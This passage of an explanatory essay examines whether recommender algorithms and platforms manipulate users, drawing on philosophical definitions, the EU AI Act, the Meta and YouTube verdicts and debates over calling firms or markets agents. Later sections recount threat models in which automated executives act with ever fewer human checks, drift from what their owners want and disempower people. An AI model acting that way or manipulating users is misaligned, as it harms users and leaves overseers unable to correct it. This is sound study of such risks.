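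He also separates manipulating from being manipulated. *(Online) Manipulation* defines only what the manipulator does, while *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* proposes that people are manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour in the relevant way. Technology can enable injustice, so on this view it can leave people manipulated whatever its designers intended. For the night feed, we would have to decide whether profiting from someone's sleeplessness is unjust, and we can't settle that by measuring the feed.

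### Can the machine be the manipulator?

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2024) look for a definition of manipulation that is narrower than indifference but doesn't require intention. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. After training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are repelled but can't look away. Something is manipulating these viewers, but it seems wrong to say that the engineer is, because the engineer didn't expect this to happen.

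Pepp and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making and exists partly because it tends to do that to people. Without the second condition, the definition would be too broad. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. The stranger's face would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows those videos because of what they do to viewers.

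To apply the condition to the night feed, suppose that sleepless people would choose, if they stopped to think, to watch the frightening videos for 2 minutes, but they actually watch for 9. If they watched only as long as they would choose, a retrained ranker would predict 2 minutes for the frightening videos and put the calm ones, at 4 minutes, first. The frightening videos are therefore at the top because they hold people against their better judgement, which is manipulation on this account.

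If sleepless people would choose 6 minutes of the frightening videos, those videos would rank above the calm ones even without their extra hold, so the extra hold would no longer explain their position. Likewise, the sourdough video isn't manipulative if the baker is glad to watch all of it. This definition can therefore separate the night feed from ordinary recommendations, but applying it requires finding out what people would choose on reflection, which clicks don't record.

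The calculation resembles the adaptation test, since both depend on what would happen if an action had different effects. But Pepp and colleagues' condition concerns how the behaviour came about. A frozen ranker can meet it if past viewers' reactions shaped its predictions, even though it would no longer respond if viewers began to react differently. So a ranker could manipulate people under this definition without being an agent in our working sense. Proving manipulation therefore would not prove that there is an agent, let alone one that spans several companies.

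### Four things to measure

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and consider how to measure each. They don't settle on a definition.

Researchers can look for an incentive to change people by drawing a causal graph and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person. If the night feed's reward counts a whole week of watching, one path runs from tonight's video to lost sleep, to another night awake, to more watching. Counting only tonight's watching removes that path but leaves the one from the video to tonight's watching.

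A language model can also learn manipulative phrasing from the novels in its training data, without being rewarded for its effect on readers. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at the whole training process as well as the objective. A system may also have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, so the incentive alone isn't enough for manipulation.

The paper defines intent as a system's reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and makes no claim about consciousness. It cites four conditions proposed by Ashton, a co-author. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The night ranker could have shown calm videos, and it predicts, observes and benefits from the user's watching, so it arguably intends the user to watch. It doesn't intend the user's lost sleep,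 because it neither predicts nor observes how the user sleeps.

Examining a system's internals often can't show what it foresees. The paper suggests using the adaptation test instead, since a system that keeps adjusting to preserve its influence on people appears to plan that influence. But intent to influence isn't enough for manipulation. For example, a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster is meant to change what they believe, and they may have asked it to.

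Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they know is unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test whether people can predict what the system will do, for instance by asking which of two videos the feed will put first at noon and which at 2 a.m. They would also have to decide which kind of ignorance matters, since a person might not know how a feed selects what to show, how engineers trained it, or that it is selecting anything at all. Covert influence also isn't always manipulation, since a feed can silently remove fraudulent advertisements without manipulating anyone.

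Under the paper's definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The result depends on what "without it" means. Suppose our user sleeps five hours with the night feed, five and a quarter with a chronological feed, and six with no app. The night feed then reduces her sleep by a quarter of an hour compared with the chronological feed, or by an hour compared with no app. Harm can also happen without manipulation, as when accurate news of a disaster keeps people awake. Some would say that manipulation can happen without harm too. For example, making people organ donors unless they opt out raises registrations because changing a default takes effort, which can seem manipulative even to those who welcome the result.

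Three axes together may not be enough to establish manipulation. A program that sometimes tries actions at random might take a covert, harmful action that increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues would hesitate to call that manipulation, because the program took the action by accident and does not take it consistently.

### Scoring autoplay

Autoplay, which starts the next video without waiting for the viewer, is a good feature to score because it became an issue in court. Suppose a site asks all its users how long they would like to watch that evening, and they say 30 minutes on average. The site then switches autoplay off for a random half of them.

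| Axis | What to measure | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Watching time with autoplay on and off | 48 minutes and 33 minutes | High |
| Intent | Whether staff drop autoplay if it starts to reduce watching over a month | They drop it | High for the firm, none for the feature |
| Covertness | How much time people think autoplay adds | They guess 5 minutes when it adds 15 | Medium |
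| Harm | How far people overshoot the time they wanted | 18 minutes with autoplay, 3 without | Depends on what they gave up |

The intent row has two scores because autoplay is a fixed rule, like the thermostat, while the staff who keep it in place do adapt. The covertness score is medium because everyone can see the next video start and may be able to switch autoplay off, but they underestimate how much it affects their evening.

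The last row relies on asking people in advance how they want to use a platform, an idea that Carroll and colleagues call promising. This avoids having an outsider decide what is good for them. But someone may stay longer than they planned because the film was better than they expected, so we should also ask afterwards whether they are glad they stayed. Carroll and colleagues also warn that platforms have a conflict of interest here, since many people would ask to spend less time on them.

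Given these scores, the definitions differ on whether autoplay is manipulation. If manipulation requires hidden influence, the answer depends on whether underestimating an effect by two thirds counts as not knowing about it. On Klenk's account, autoplay is manipulation because it exists to keep people watching and nobody chose it to show them why they should. For Pepp and colleagues, the 15 extra minutes matter most, if people would not have chosen them on reflection.

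### The wording of the European ban

Legislators have had to choose among these definitions. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. To fall under the ban, a system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

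The word "effect" means that a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. But "purposefully" describes the technique, so purpose still matters at an earlier step. If only a person can have a purpose, the night feed falls outside the ban in February, when nobody knows about the pattern, but may fall under it from March. If a technique can have a purpose through its function, as in Klenk's later account, the ban could apply from the start. A regulator would still have to show that lost sleep amounts to significant harm and that the videos, rather than the insomnia, caused it.

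The paragraph also doesn't require secrecy. Subliminal techniques are hidden by definition, but the ban covers manipulative techniques as a separate category. The ban applies to AI systems, so it fits a ranker better than a page that loads more posts as the user scrolls, which needs no AI.

Other laws on manipulation also differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence, so a firm's internal discussions can affect a case even under these laws.

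Mbioh's more basic objection is that European and British law treats agency as something each user possesses and platforms as tools that users act through. He argues that recommenders now predict people so accurately that we can no longer separate what users intend from where the platform directs them, and that agency arises between the two. But accurate prediction is not enough to establish control. We could use a timetable to predict a commuter's movements almost perfectly, even if it had not shaped her wish to get to work. To establish control, we would need evidence that people act differently when the recommendations change, which experiments have found for some outcomes but not for others.

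### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

American courts have considered similar questions under ordinary negligence law. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM or Kaley, who said she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by both Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

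Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a jury can find it without finding that anyone meant to cause harm, or that an algorithm meant anything. According to the newspaper's summary, the finding against Meta was that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That description combines an aim with indifference, much like Klenk's account, although his account concerns indifference to people's reasons rather than to their welfare.

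The punitive award suggests a harsher judgement. California allows such damages for malice, oppression or fraud, and it defines malice to include conscious disregard for other people's safety as well as intent to injure. Even then, the state of mind that matters is that of the company and the people who run it.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case brought by the state. The Los Angeles Times reports a finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, while Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* describes a finding that Meta misled users about how safe the platforms were for children. The difference matters because a company that misleads people about its product is itself hiding something from them, which is more directly covert than using an opaque ranking formula. Meta disagrees with the verdict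 and has said it will appeal.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. The result could affect many other claims, although one jury's verdict does not decide any of them. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 pending cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court there.

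### Causation and free speech

Meta's main answer on causation is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Teenage mental health is surely complex, but that doesn't contradict the verdict. A substantial factor need not be the only one, and the jury named two companies. A stronger objection is that no one can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, and a jury that has heard her story may find a cause more easily than a statistician would.

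The experiments on feeds can't settle this. They mostly involved adults, and their small average effects are compatible with serious harm to a few people but also with no harm to the person in court. Researchers could get closer to an answer by switching off autoplay, notifications or endless scrolling for randomly chosen teenagers and tracking their sleep and mood, with the heaviest users analysed separately.

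The companies' legal objection concerns speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta argues that this improperly gets around both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, Kuhl ruled that Section 230 does not address design choices, and she noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

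A design feature can affect how long people watch, though critics can fairly object that this effect is never wholly separate from content, since design holds people only when there is something to see. In our autoplay experiment, both groups could watch the same videos, but the group with autoplay watched for 15 minutes longer. A court can attribute those extra minutes to autoplay without judging the videos themselves.

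This reasoning works less well for the ranker. The night feed does harm by choosing frightening videos over calm ones, and a lawyer can hardly explain what is wrong with that choice without mentioning what the videos show. Legal Reader lists recommendations, endless scrolling and notifications among the features that Kaley's lawyers blamed, but recommendations are the hardest of these to separate from content. The part of a platform that looks most like an agent may therefore be the hardest to challenge under American law, while a simple rule such as autoplay is easier.

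### Does blaming the algorithm excuse the firm?

Some people object to calling algorithms agents or manipulators because it lets companies blame the algorithm instead of the people who built it, set its target and took the profits. Frances Haugen's account of Facebook keeps the focus on those people by describing many individual choices that the company made for business reasons.

Those who think that machines can manipulate people don't think this excuses the people who make them. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator, but say companies have a duty to take precautions before they release something that might manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues argue that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers, even if it behaves in ways they couldn't predict. Similarly, in many places, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor has to pay, even though the owner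 never wanted it to bite and the dog is much more of an agent than any ranking algorithm.

A company might admit that it is responsible for its ranker in general but say that it couldn't have foreseen this particular result. For the night feed, that could be a reasonable defence in the first weeks, but it gets weaker with every month in which the company could have compared its night-time users with its daytime ones and didn't. Unpredictable behaviour is a reason to test more, particularly when the company already runs experiments to find out what holds people's attention and could use the same methods to find out how this harms them.

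Companies can also shift responsibility towards users. Meta and Google point to the parental controls and screen-time tools they offer, and Legal Reader comments that this seems to blame people for not using them. These tools matter because a person who could easily have switched a feature off has more control than one who couldn't. But our sleepless user is least able to use them when the feed influences her most. Ending the feed at 2 a.m. by default, unless she had chosen otherwise the afternoon before, would respect her decision better than offering a settings menu.

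Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms contribute to one harm. Suppose the user moves between three apps that have all learned to show frightening videos at night. Each company can argue that the other two would have kept her awake anyway. If we could blame only a single agent, we might have to treat the three companies as one to hold anybody responsible, and nothing about rival platforms justifies that. The Los Angeles verdict shows that we don't need to, because the jury found two competitors each at fault for harm to the same person without finding that they had coordinated or shared a goal.

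This leaves out harm that no company's carelessness explains. If creators have learned over ten years that frightening videos do well, every platform may have more of those videos, including one that has fixed its own ranker. A court can ask whether a firm took reasonable care with its weights and features, but it has no similar way to deal with the habits of millions of people who adapted to them. Any remedy would therefore have to come from rules that change what all the platforms reward.

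## Ask what the word "agent" adds to a description of incentives

Anyone who writes rules for all platforms has to forecast how the platforms will respond. They can list the incentives of each ranker, employee, creator and rival firm, or they can name one goal for the whole system. Some writers think the goal adds nothing to the list. Others keep it because it gives good forecasts with less work. Critics of the word "agent" think it does harm because it suggests planning and secrecy that nobody has found.

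### Patterns that nobody designed

Adam Smith gave the best-known explanation of this kind in 1776, in a passage that Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets* reprints. Smith wrote that someone who directs an industry so that its produce has the greatest value "intends only his own gain", but an "invisible hand" leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". The hand is a metaphor for what happens when many people each look after themselves.

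Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, applies the term to any explanation of a pattern that seems to need a designer but comes from people who had no such pattern in mind. He describes two processes that can produce such patterns. A filter removes whatever doesn't fit, as when product experiments eliminate features that lower the chosen measure. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, as creators do when they copy what ranks well. These adjustments can also act as a filter. Once most creators write to get replies, a newcomer who doesn't may never find an audience.

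The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit developed the idea in 1978, using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) recounts the example. Thirty-five white and 35 black people live in random order along a row of 70 houses. Each person wants only to avoid being in a racial minority among their own house and the four on each side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that suits them. After two rounds of moving, everyone is satisfied and the row has split into six segregated clusters.

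Saying that the street "wants" to be divided adds nothing useful to a description of its residents' preferences. Both correctly predict that the street would divide again if we reshuffled the residents, but only the description of their preferences predicts that it would mix if they came to prefer mixed neighbours.

Ullmann-Margalit required that, in an invisible-hand explanation, nobody foresee or intend the overall pattern. Curren finds this too strict, since a trader might foresee the price of beets, and even try to influence it, without having any power over it. He requires only that no person or group combine the foresight, the effort and the power. Probably nobody combines all three across the industry. But the managers of one platform do if they see in an experiment that a change makes people angrier, want the extra replies, and launch the change. An invisible-hand explanation therefore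 suits the industry better than it suits a single firm's product.

Nozick raises a case between the two, in which designers set up an institution so that people following their own incentives will produce a pattern that the designers chose but the people inside may not see. A platform that raises the weight it gives replies to get more conversation is such an institution, and creators can bring about the result without knowing that the weight exists.

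Curren also separates how a pattern arose from why it lasts. To explain why it lasts, we have to show how the parts keep each other going, as we would explain a running engine by its carburettor and ignition. For example, angry posts might have started spreading because of a bitter election and kept spreading because the ranker counts replies. If so, a calmer election would not get rid of them.

### Roles that anyone can fill

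In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch examines what keeps such patterns going. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and whoever is in front does more of the navigating. It can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing only that person's.

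Critch's main example is a story about a future economy. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending is the same each time because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch declines to call this pressure an agent because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth.

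He gives two explanations of the ending and considers them compatible, as chemical and biological explanations are. One attributes the ending to many agents who each played a part, and the other to the competition that shaped what they did. The first suggests making every agent care more about people, and the second suggests easing the competition. For a feed, we could compare the explanations by looking at what happens when someone is replaced. If a new head of product with the same bonus makes the same choices as the last one, the role explains more about those choices than the person does.

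In the discussion of the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners get nothing out of it. Software that did what shareholders wanted could compete just as hard and then hand over the proceeds. The story therefore seemed to him to depend on software that serves its owners badly, which is a fault in individual systems. He also thought that looking after people would cost a competitor very little. Someone who saved 95% of their income when the average was 99% would, by his rough estimate, lose half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.)

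Critch answered that serving an owner well is a matter of degree. In his account, company boards let their automated chief executives act with fewer and fewer checks because rival boards are doing the same. Each board approves every step but wishes that everyone would stop, so the failure is one of bargaining between boards. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of the fault he meant. In practice, they disagree about whether researchers can do more good by improving the software or by helping its owners reach agreements.

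Feeds differ from this story in who gets hurt. A ranker that keeps a sleepless user on the feed until 3 a.m. may serve the platform's shareholders very well while harming the user. Making every ranker do exactly what its owner wants wouldn't remove that harm. Easing competition might reduce it, though a platform with no rivals could also profit from keeping people awake.

### One goal in place of a long list

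In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2019) argues that a concept's usefulness justifies it in science, and that every model contains fictions anyway. Equations for rabbit populations, for example, allow fractions of a rabbit. Similarly, biologists often predict a trait by asking what would be best for the organism, and "best" makes sense only if something has a goal. They need not believe that the organism has reached the optimum.

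We can use the same reasoning to predict how a firm would get round a ban. In the earlier illustration, the quarrel outscored the holiday photograph by 0.29 to 0.15 because of its reply term. Suppose a regulator forbids the platform to count predicted replies. The photograph now scores 0.10 and the quarrel −0.01. If we treat the firm as an agent that wants engagement, we expect it to look for another signal that gives quarrels a high score. It might start to count the chance that a user opens the replies without writing one, say 0.02 for the photograph and 0.08 for the quarrel. With a weight of 2 on this new term, the quarrel again ranks first, by 0.15 to 0.14.

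We could have made the same forecast from a list of incentives, but we would have needed to know who edits the formula, what their bonus depends on and who reviews their work. Forecasting from the single goal takes less information. However, we can't use it to predict which signal the firm will choose, and our forecast would be wrong if a review committee with different priorities blocked the new term.

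Gardner also insists that anyone using the method specify who the agent is. In his theory, a social group counts as an agent that maximises its fitness only if selection within the group is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can describe the cell as pursuing its own goal or as one part of the body's response. He accepts both descriptions because they give the same prediction. A firm whose teams all earn the same bonus and adjust to one another could be a similar case. Rival platforms are not a similar case, because what one gains another often loses.

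### Can evolution be an agent?

People who call the market an agent often mean the process that keeps some firms and eliminates others. Biologists have the same difficulty with natural selection. In a review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson explains that Okasha separates two ways of talking. One describes the things evolution produces as agents, for example by saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. The other describes natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best designs. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often goes too far.

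His condition for the first is unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Some flowering plants produce no pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Male sterility helps those genes spread, so we can call it the genes' goal but not the plant's. Groups usually fail the condition because their members have selfish interests, and Okasha accepts them as agents only when they closely resemble a single organism.

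Okasha finds no theoretical reason to believe that natural selection always maximises fitness. Biologists have to check case by case whether a trait is well adapted.

On this view, "TikTok wants watch time" is a safer claim than "the attention economy wants us distracted". The first is justified to the extent that the company's teams work toward the same goal. The second attributes a goal to the process that selects among companies, and we have even less reason to expect that process to maximise anything, since so few large platforms have come and gone. Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle every case, because it comes in degrees. People often have conflicting desires and remain agents, so a company with some internal quarrels could still be one.

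### What the word brings with it

*Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) quotes and disagrees with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes two kinds of story about agents that people find especially gripping. In one, a large and benevolent agent arranges everything for the best. In the other, hidden agents, often small, pursue plans that conflict with ours, as in tales of demonic possession. He puts selfish genes and memes in the second group. An algorithm that quietly steers humanity would fit there too. The appeal of such a story is a reason to distrust how natural it feels, though it doesn't make the story false.

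In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) make the related complaint that words such as "belief" and "planning" in AI research add no mathematical detail to an account of what a neural network computes, and can hide how it works. They would reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. They concede that talk of agents can be a useful shortcut. A description that omits the mechanism can still yield good predictions, as with the firm that found a substitute for replies.

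People who hear "agent" may infer that the system plans years ahead, hides its purpose and will resist attempts to switch it off. Passing the adaptation test is not evidence for any of these traits.

A technical forecast can guard against the mistake by stating the goal, the boundary and the time allowed. Headlines rarely have room for that, but "the company keeps whatever raises watch time" is almost as short as "the algorithm wants your attention" and doesn't invite the same inferences.

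### Are corporations already superintelligent?

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay, starts from a thought experiment about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI eventually kills everyone and arranges for the button to be pressed rapidly forever. The author thinks profit-maximising firms are already such a machine. In this account, pursuing profit was for a long time nearly the same as improving people's lives, but then firms began to reshape the world to suit themselves. The author admits to putting these thoughts together hastily and says they need "about a million caveats".

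Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* has become a common reference for the same worry. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. In Alexander's examples, competitors give up one thing they value after another to stay competitive, until all of them are worse off. Although the essay is named after a god, it explains this result by incentives, without requiring that anyone want it.

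In later versions on internet forums, people argue that markets are superintelligent because they produce far more than unorganised people could, grow exponentially and are too complicated for anyone to understand. One of them concluded that these properties can't be enough to make something a threat to human survival, because people have lived with markets for centuries.

But a system can produce a great deal without being able to aim at any chosen result. One critic imagined 15 cats trading objects through chutes in the walls. Trade might leave the cats better off, but so little information passes through the chutes that the cats still could not learn abstract mathematics, which a single human brain could learn.

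A defender of corporate intelligence gave a better example, a hypothetical gym chain that gets half its revenue from members who have stopped coming. Its chief executive sets targets for less phone time with customers and fewer lost members. Staff try many versions of the phone menu and tend to undo those that increase cancellations. Members who want to leave end up facing a maze of options that nobody set out to build. The defender thought this trial and error would beat anything the chief executive could plan, while an opponent thought an unscrupulous manager could have designed the maze with less effort. Even the defender accepted that corporations are good at gaining resources but worse than individuals at reaching arbitrary goals.

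Corporations also consist of people, who can refuse an order or take documents to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did. This restraint will weaken if firms replace those people with software. Another objection is that firms do not evolve as organisms do. An organism passes on accurate copies of its genes, so small improvements can build up over thousands of generations. A successful firm has no offspring, and its rivals copy only parts of it. The cunning design of a phone menu or a feed must therefore come mostly from the firm's own people and experiments.

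### Five interventions

We can test whether "agent" adds anything by writing down, before an intervention, what each description predicts will happen. The table compares three descriptions. The first lists separate incentives, the second treats one firm as an agent that wants profit, and the third treats all the platforms as one agent that wants as much of people's attention as possible.

| Intervention | Separate incentives | One firm as an agent | All platforms as one agent |
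|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the reply weight on one platform | Quarrels sink, and staff look for a substitute only if their own targets suffer | The firm finds a substitute whatever each team's targets are | Rivals help to make up the lost attention, even at their own expense |
| Remove autoplay from one platform | Watching falls by what autoplay added | Another feature recovers part of the loss | Rivals take in its viewers only if total watching rises |
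| Tax every minute of watching | Rankers carry on until somebody changes their targets | The firm gives up minutes that earn less than the tax | Platforms accept the tax if avoiding it would cost them attention |
| Publish the ranking formula | Creators write posts to fit it | The firm changes the formula if this costs it money | Rivals don't use what they learn to take users away |
| Threaten to close one platform | Staff and creators defend their own incomes | The firm lobbies and offers concessions | Rivals defend it if closure would reduce total attention |

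Changing a weight has produced the most evidence, including from X's boost to replies between friends and a much larger change at Facebook. There is less evidence from removing a feature. In 2020, Meta experimentally removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, but it had little reason to replace them because everyone else's feed stayed the same. A court order against autoplay would be a better test, because the firm would lose the feature for all its users and might look for a substitute.

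A tax on watch time would help show whether a firm is pursuing profit or watch time itself. Suppose a video of a quarrel keeps a user watching for 9 minutes and earns half a cent a minute from advertising, while a calm video keeps them watching for 4 minutes and earns one cent a minute. The quarrel earns 4.5 cents and the calm video earns 4. A tax of 0.2 cents a minute reduces these to 2.7 and 3.2, so a firm that wants profit should switch to the calm video. If it keeps showing the quarrel, it may be pursuing watch time, or perhaps nobody has passed the tax on to the team that runs the ranker.

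Existing digital taxes mostly fall on revenue, which gives a firm no particular reason to cut minutes of use that earn little. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown there. Both a firm protecting its profit and a sales department protecting its own figures would do that.

Guides to posting appeared soon after X published its formula, as separate incentives would lead us to expect. Treating X as an agent also leads us to expect that it will change the formula if those guides start to cost it money. Someone who suspects a schemer would predict that X will move the important decisions into unpublished code. Researchers could check this by comparing live feeds with the published formula every few months. X openly says that it withholds its models for detecting broken rules, which we wouldn't expect from a schemer.

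The descriptions differ most clearly when a platform is threatened with closure. In March 2024, when the US House of Representatives was considering a bill that could ban TikTok, the company used its app to urge American users to call their representatives. The company was protecting itself, and people who worked there organised the campaign. Its rivals did not come to its defence. *The Washington Post* had reported in 2022 that Meta was paying a consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok. A single agent made up of all the platforms might let one of them close if its users moved to the others, but it would be unlikely to fund one part's attack on another.

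### Facebook's change in 2018

On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would prioritize posts that led to conversations among friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. He expected people to spend less time on the site. On 31 January, he reported that changes already made, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. With about 1.4 billion people using Facebook daily, that is around two minutes each.

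An agent whose goal was to maximise time spent that month would not have made these changes, so the simplest version of "Facebook wants your time" gave a wrong prediction. A goal of long-run profit fits the changes better, because revenue still grew by more than a third in 2018. But this goal is vague and was chosen afterwards, so it could have explained the opposite decision just as well.

In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* described internal documents that suggest a more specific goal. The company was worried that users had been commenting and interacting less, and the new formula rewarded interaction. The claim "Facebook wants interaction, and will give up some viewing time to get it" is narrow enough to test, and it would have predicted the direction of the change.

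Separate incentives explain what followed more easily. According to the *Journal*, company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage because the new formula rewarded it. They didn't need a common plan, since each wanted to be seen. The newspaper also reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes staff proposed because he worried they would reduce engagement. So we need both descriptions here. Attributing a goal to the firm helps explain why it chose the formula and was slow to correct it, while a list of incentives explains how everyone else responded to it.

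### The cost of each mistake

If we mistake the effects of incentives for the work of a schemer, we look for a culprit. Nozick calls an explanation "hidden-hand" if it shows that apparently unrelated events came from deliberate design, and he notes that such explanations tend towards theories of a ruling class or a conspiracy. Investigators may spend years searching for a secret plan. They may also remove an executive and find that the successor, with the same targets, does the same things.

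But sometimes there is a culprit. Nozick describes how a ruling class could arise without anyone intending it, because wealthy families send their children to the same schools and recruit from the same circles. In his account, that class then deliberately keeps itself in power. A harmful feed can also arise unintentionally before people decide to keep it, as the managers did with the night feed once they had noticed the pattern.

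The opposite mistake is to treat a real collective agent as a set of separate incentives and fix them one at a time. Suppose autoplay adds 15 minutes to an evening's watching. A regulator takes two years to ban it, and two months later the firm introduces a new feature that adds 12 minutes. The lasting reduction is then 3 minutes. If the next ban also takes two years, the new feature will be running for most of that time.

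A regulator who doesn't know which description is right could limit an outcome, such as how far people overshoot the time they wanted to spend. If autoplay is the only cause, the firm can meet the limit by dropping it. If the firm searches for ways round every rule, the limit gives it a reason to look for ways to reduce the overshoot, but also a reason to manipulate the measurement. It might ask people how long they want to watch just after showing them an exciting trailer, so somebody independent would have to ask the question.

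### Harm without an agent

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system plots against them. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, the pressure to treat people well declines. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For instance, a company that hardly needs workers may lobby a government that no longer depends on those workers' taxes.

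The argument resembles Critch's, and critics can answer it much as Christiano answered him. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, the users can ask them for warnings and for help negotiating better rules. Another commenter on Critch's post added that a few powerful governments could impose such rules, and that they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human survival. Defenders can reply that a warning helps only if people act on it, and that each government may decline to regulate because it expects its rivals to carry on.

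Feeds are still early in any such decline, because platforms depend heavily on people. Advertisers pay to reach human buyers, so a platform that drives its users away loses its income. This limits how badly a platform can treat its users, but only slightly if they find it hard to leave. The limit would weaken if software did most of the buying, since a platform could then earn money from advertisers without holding anyone's attention.
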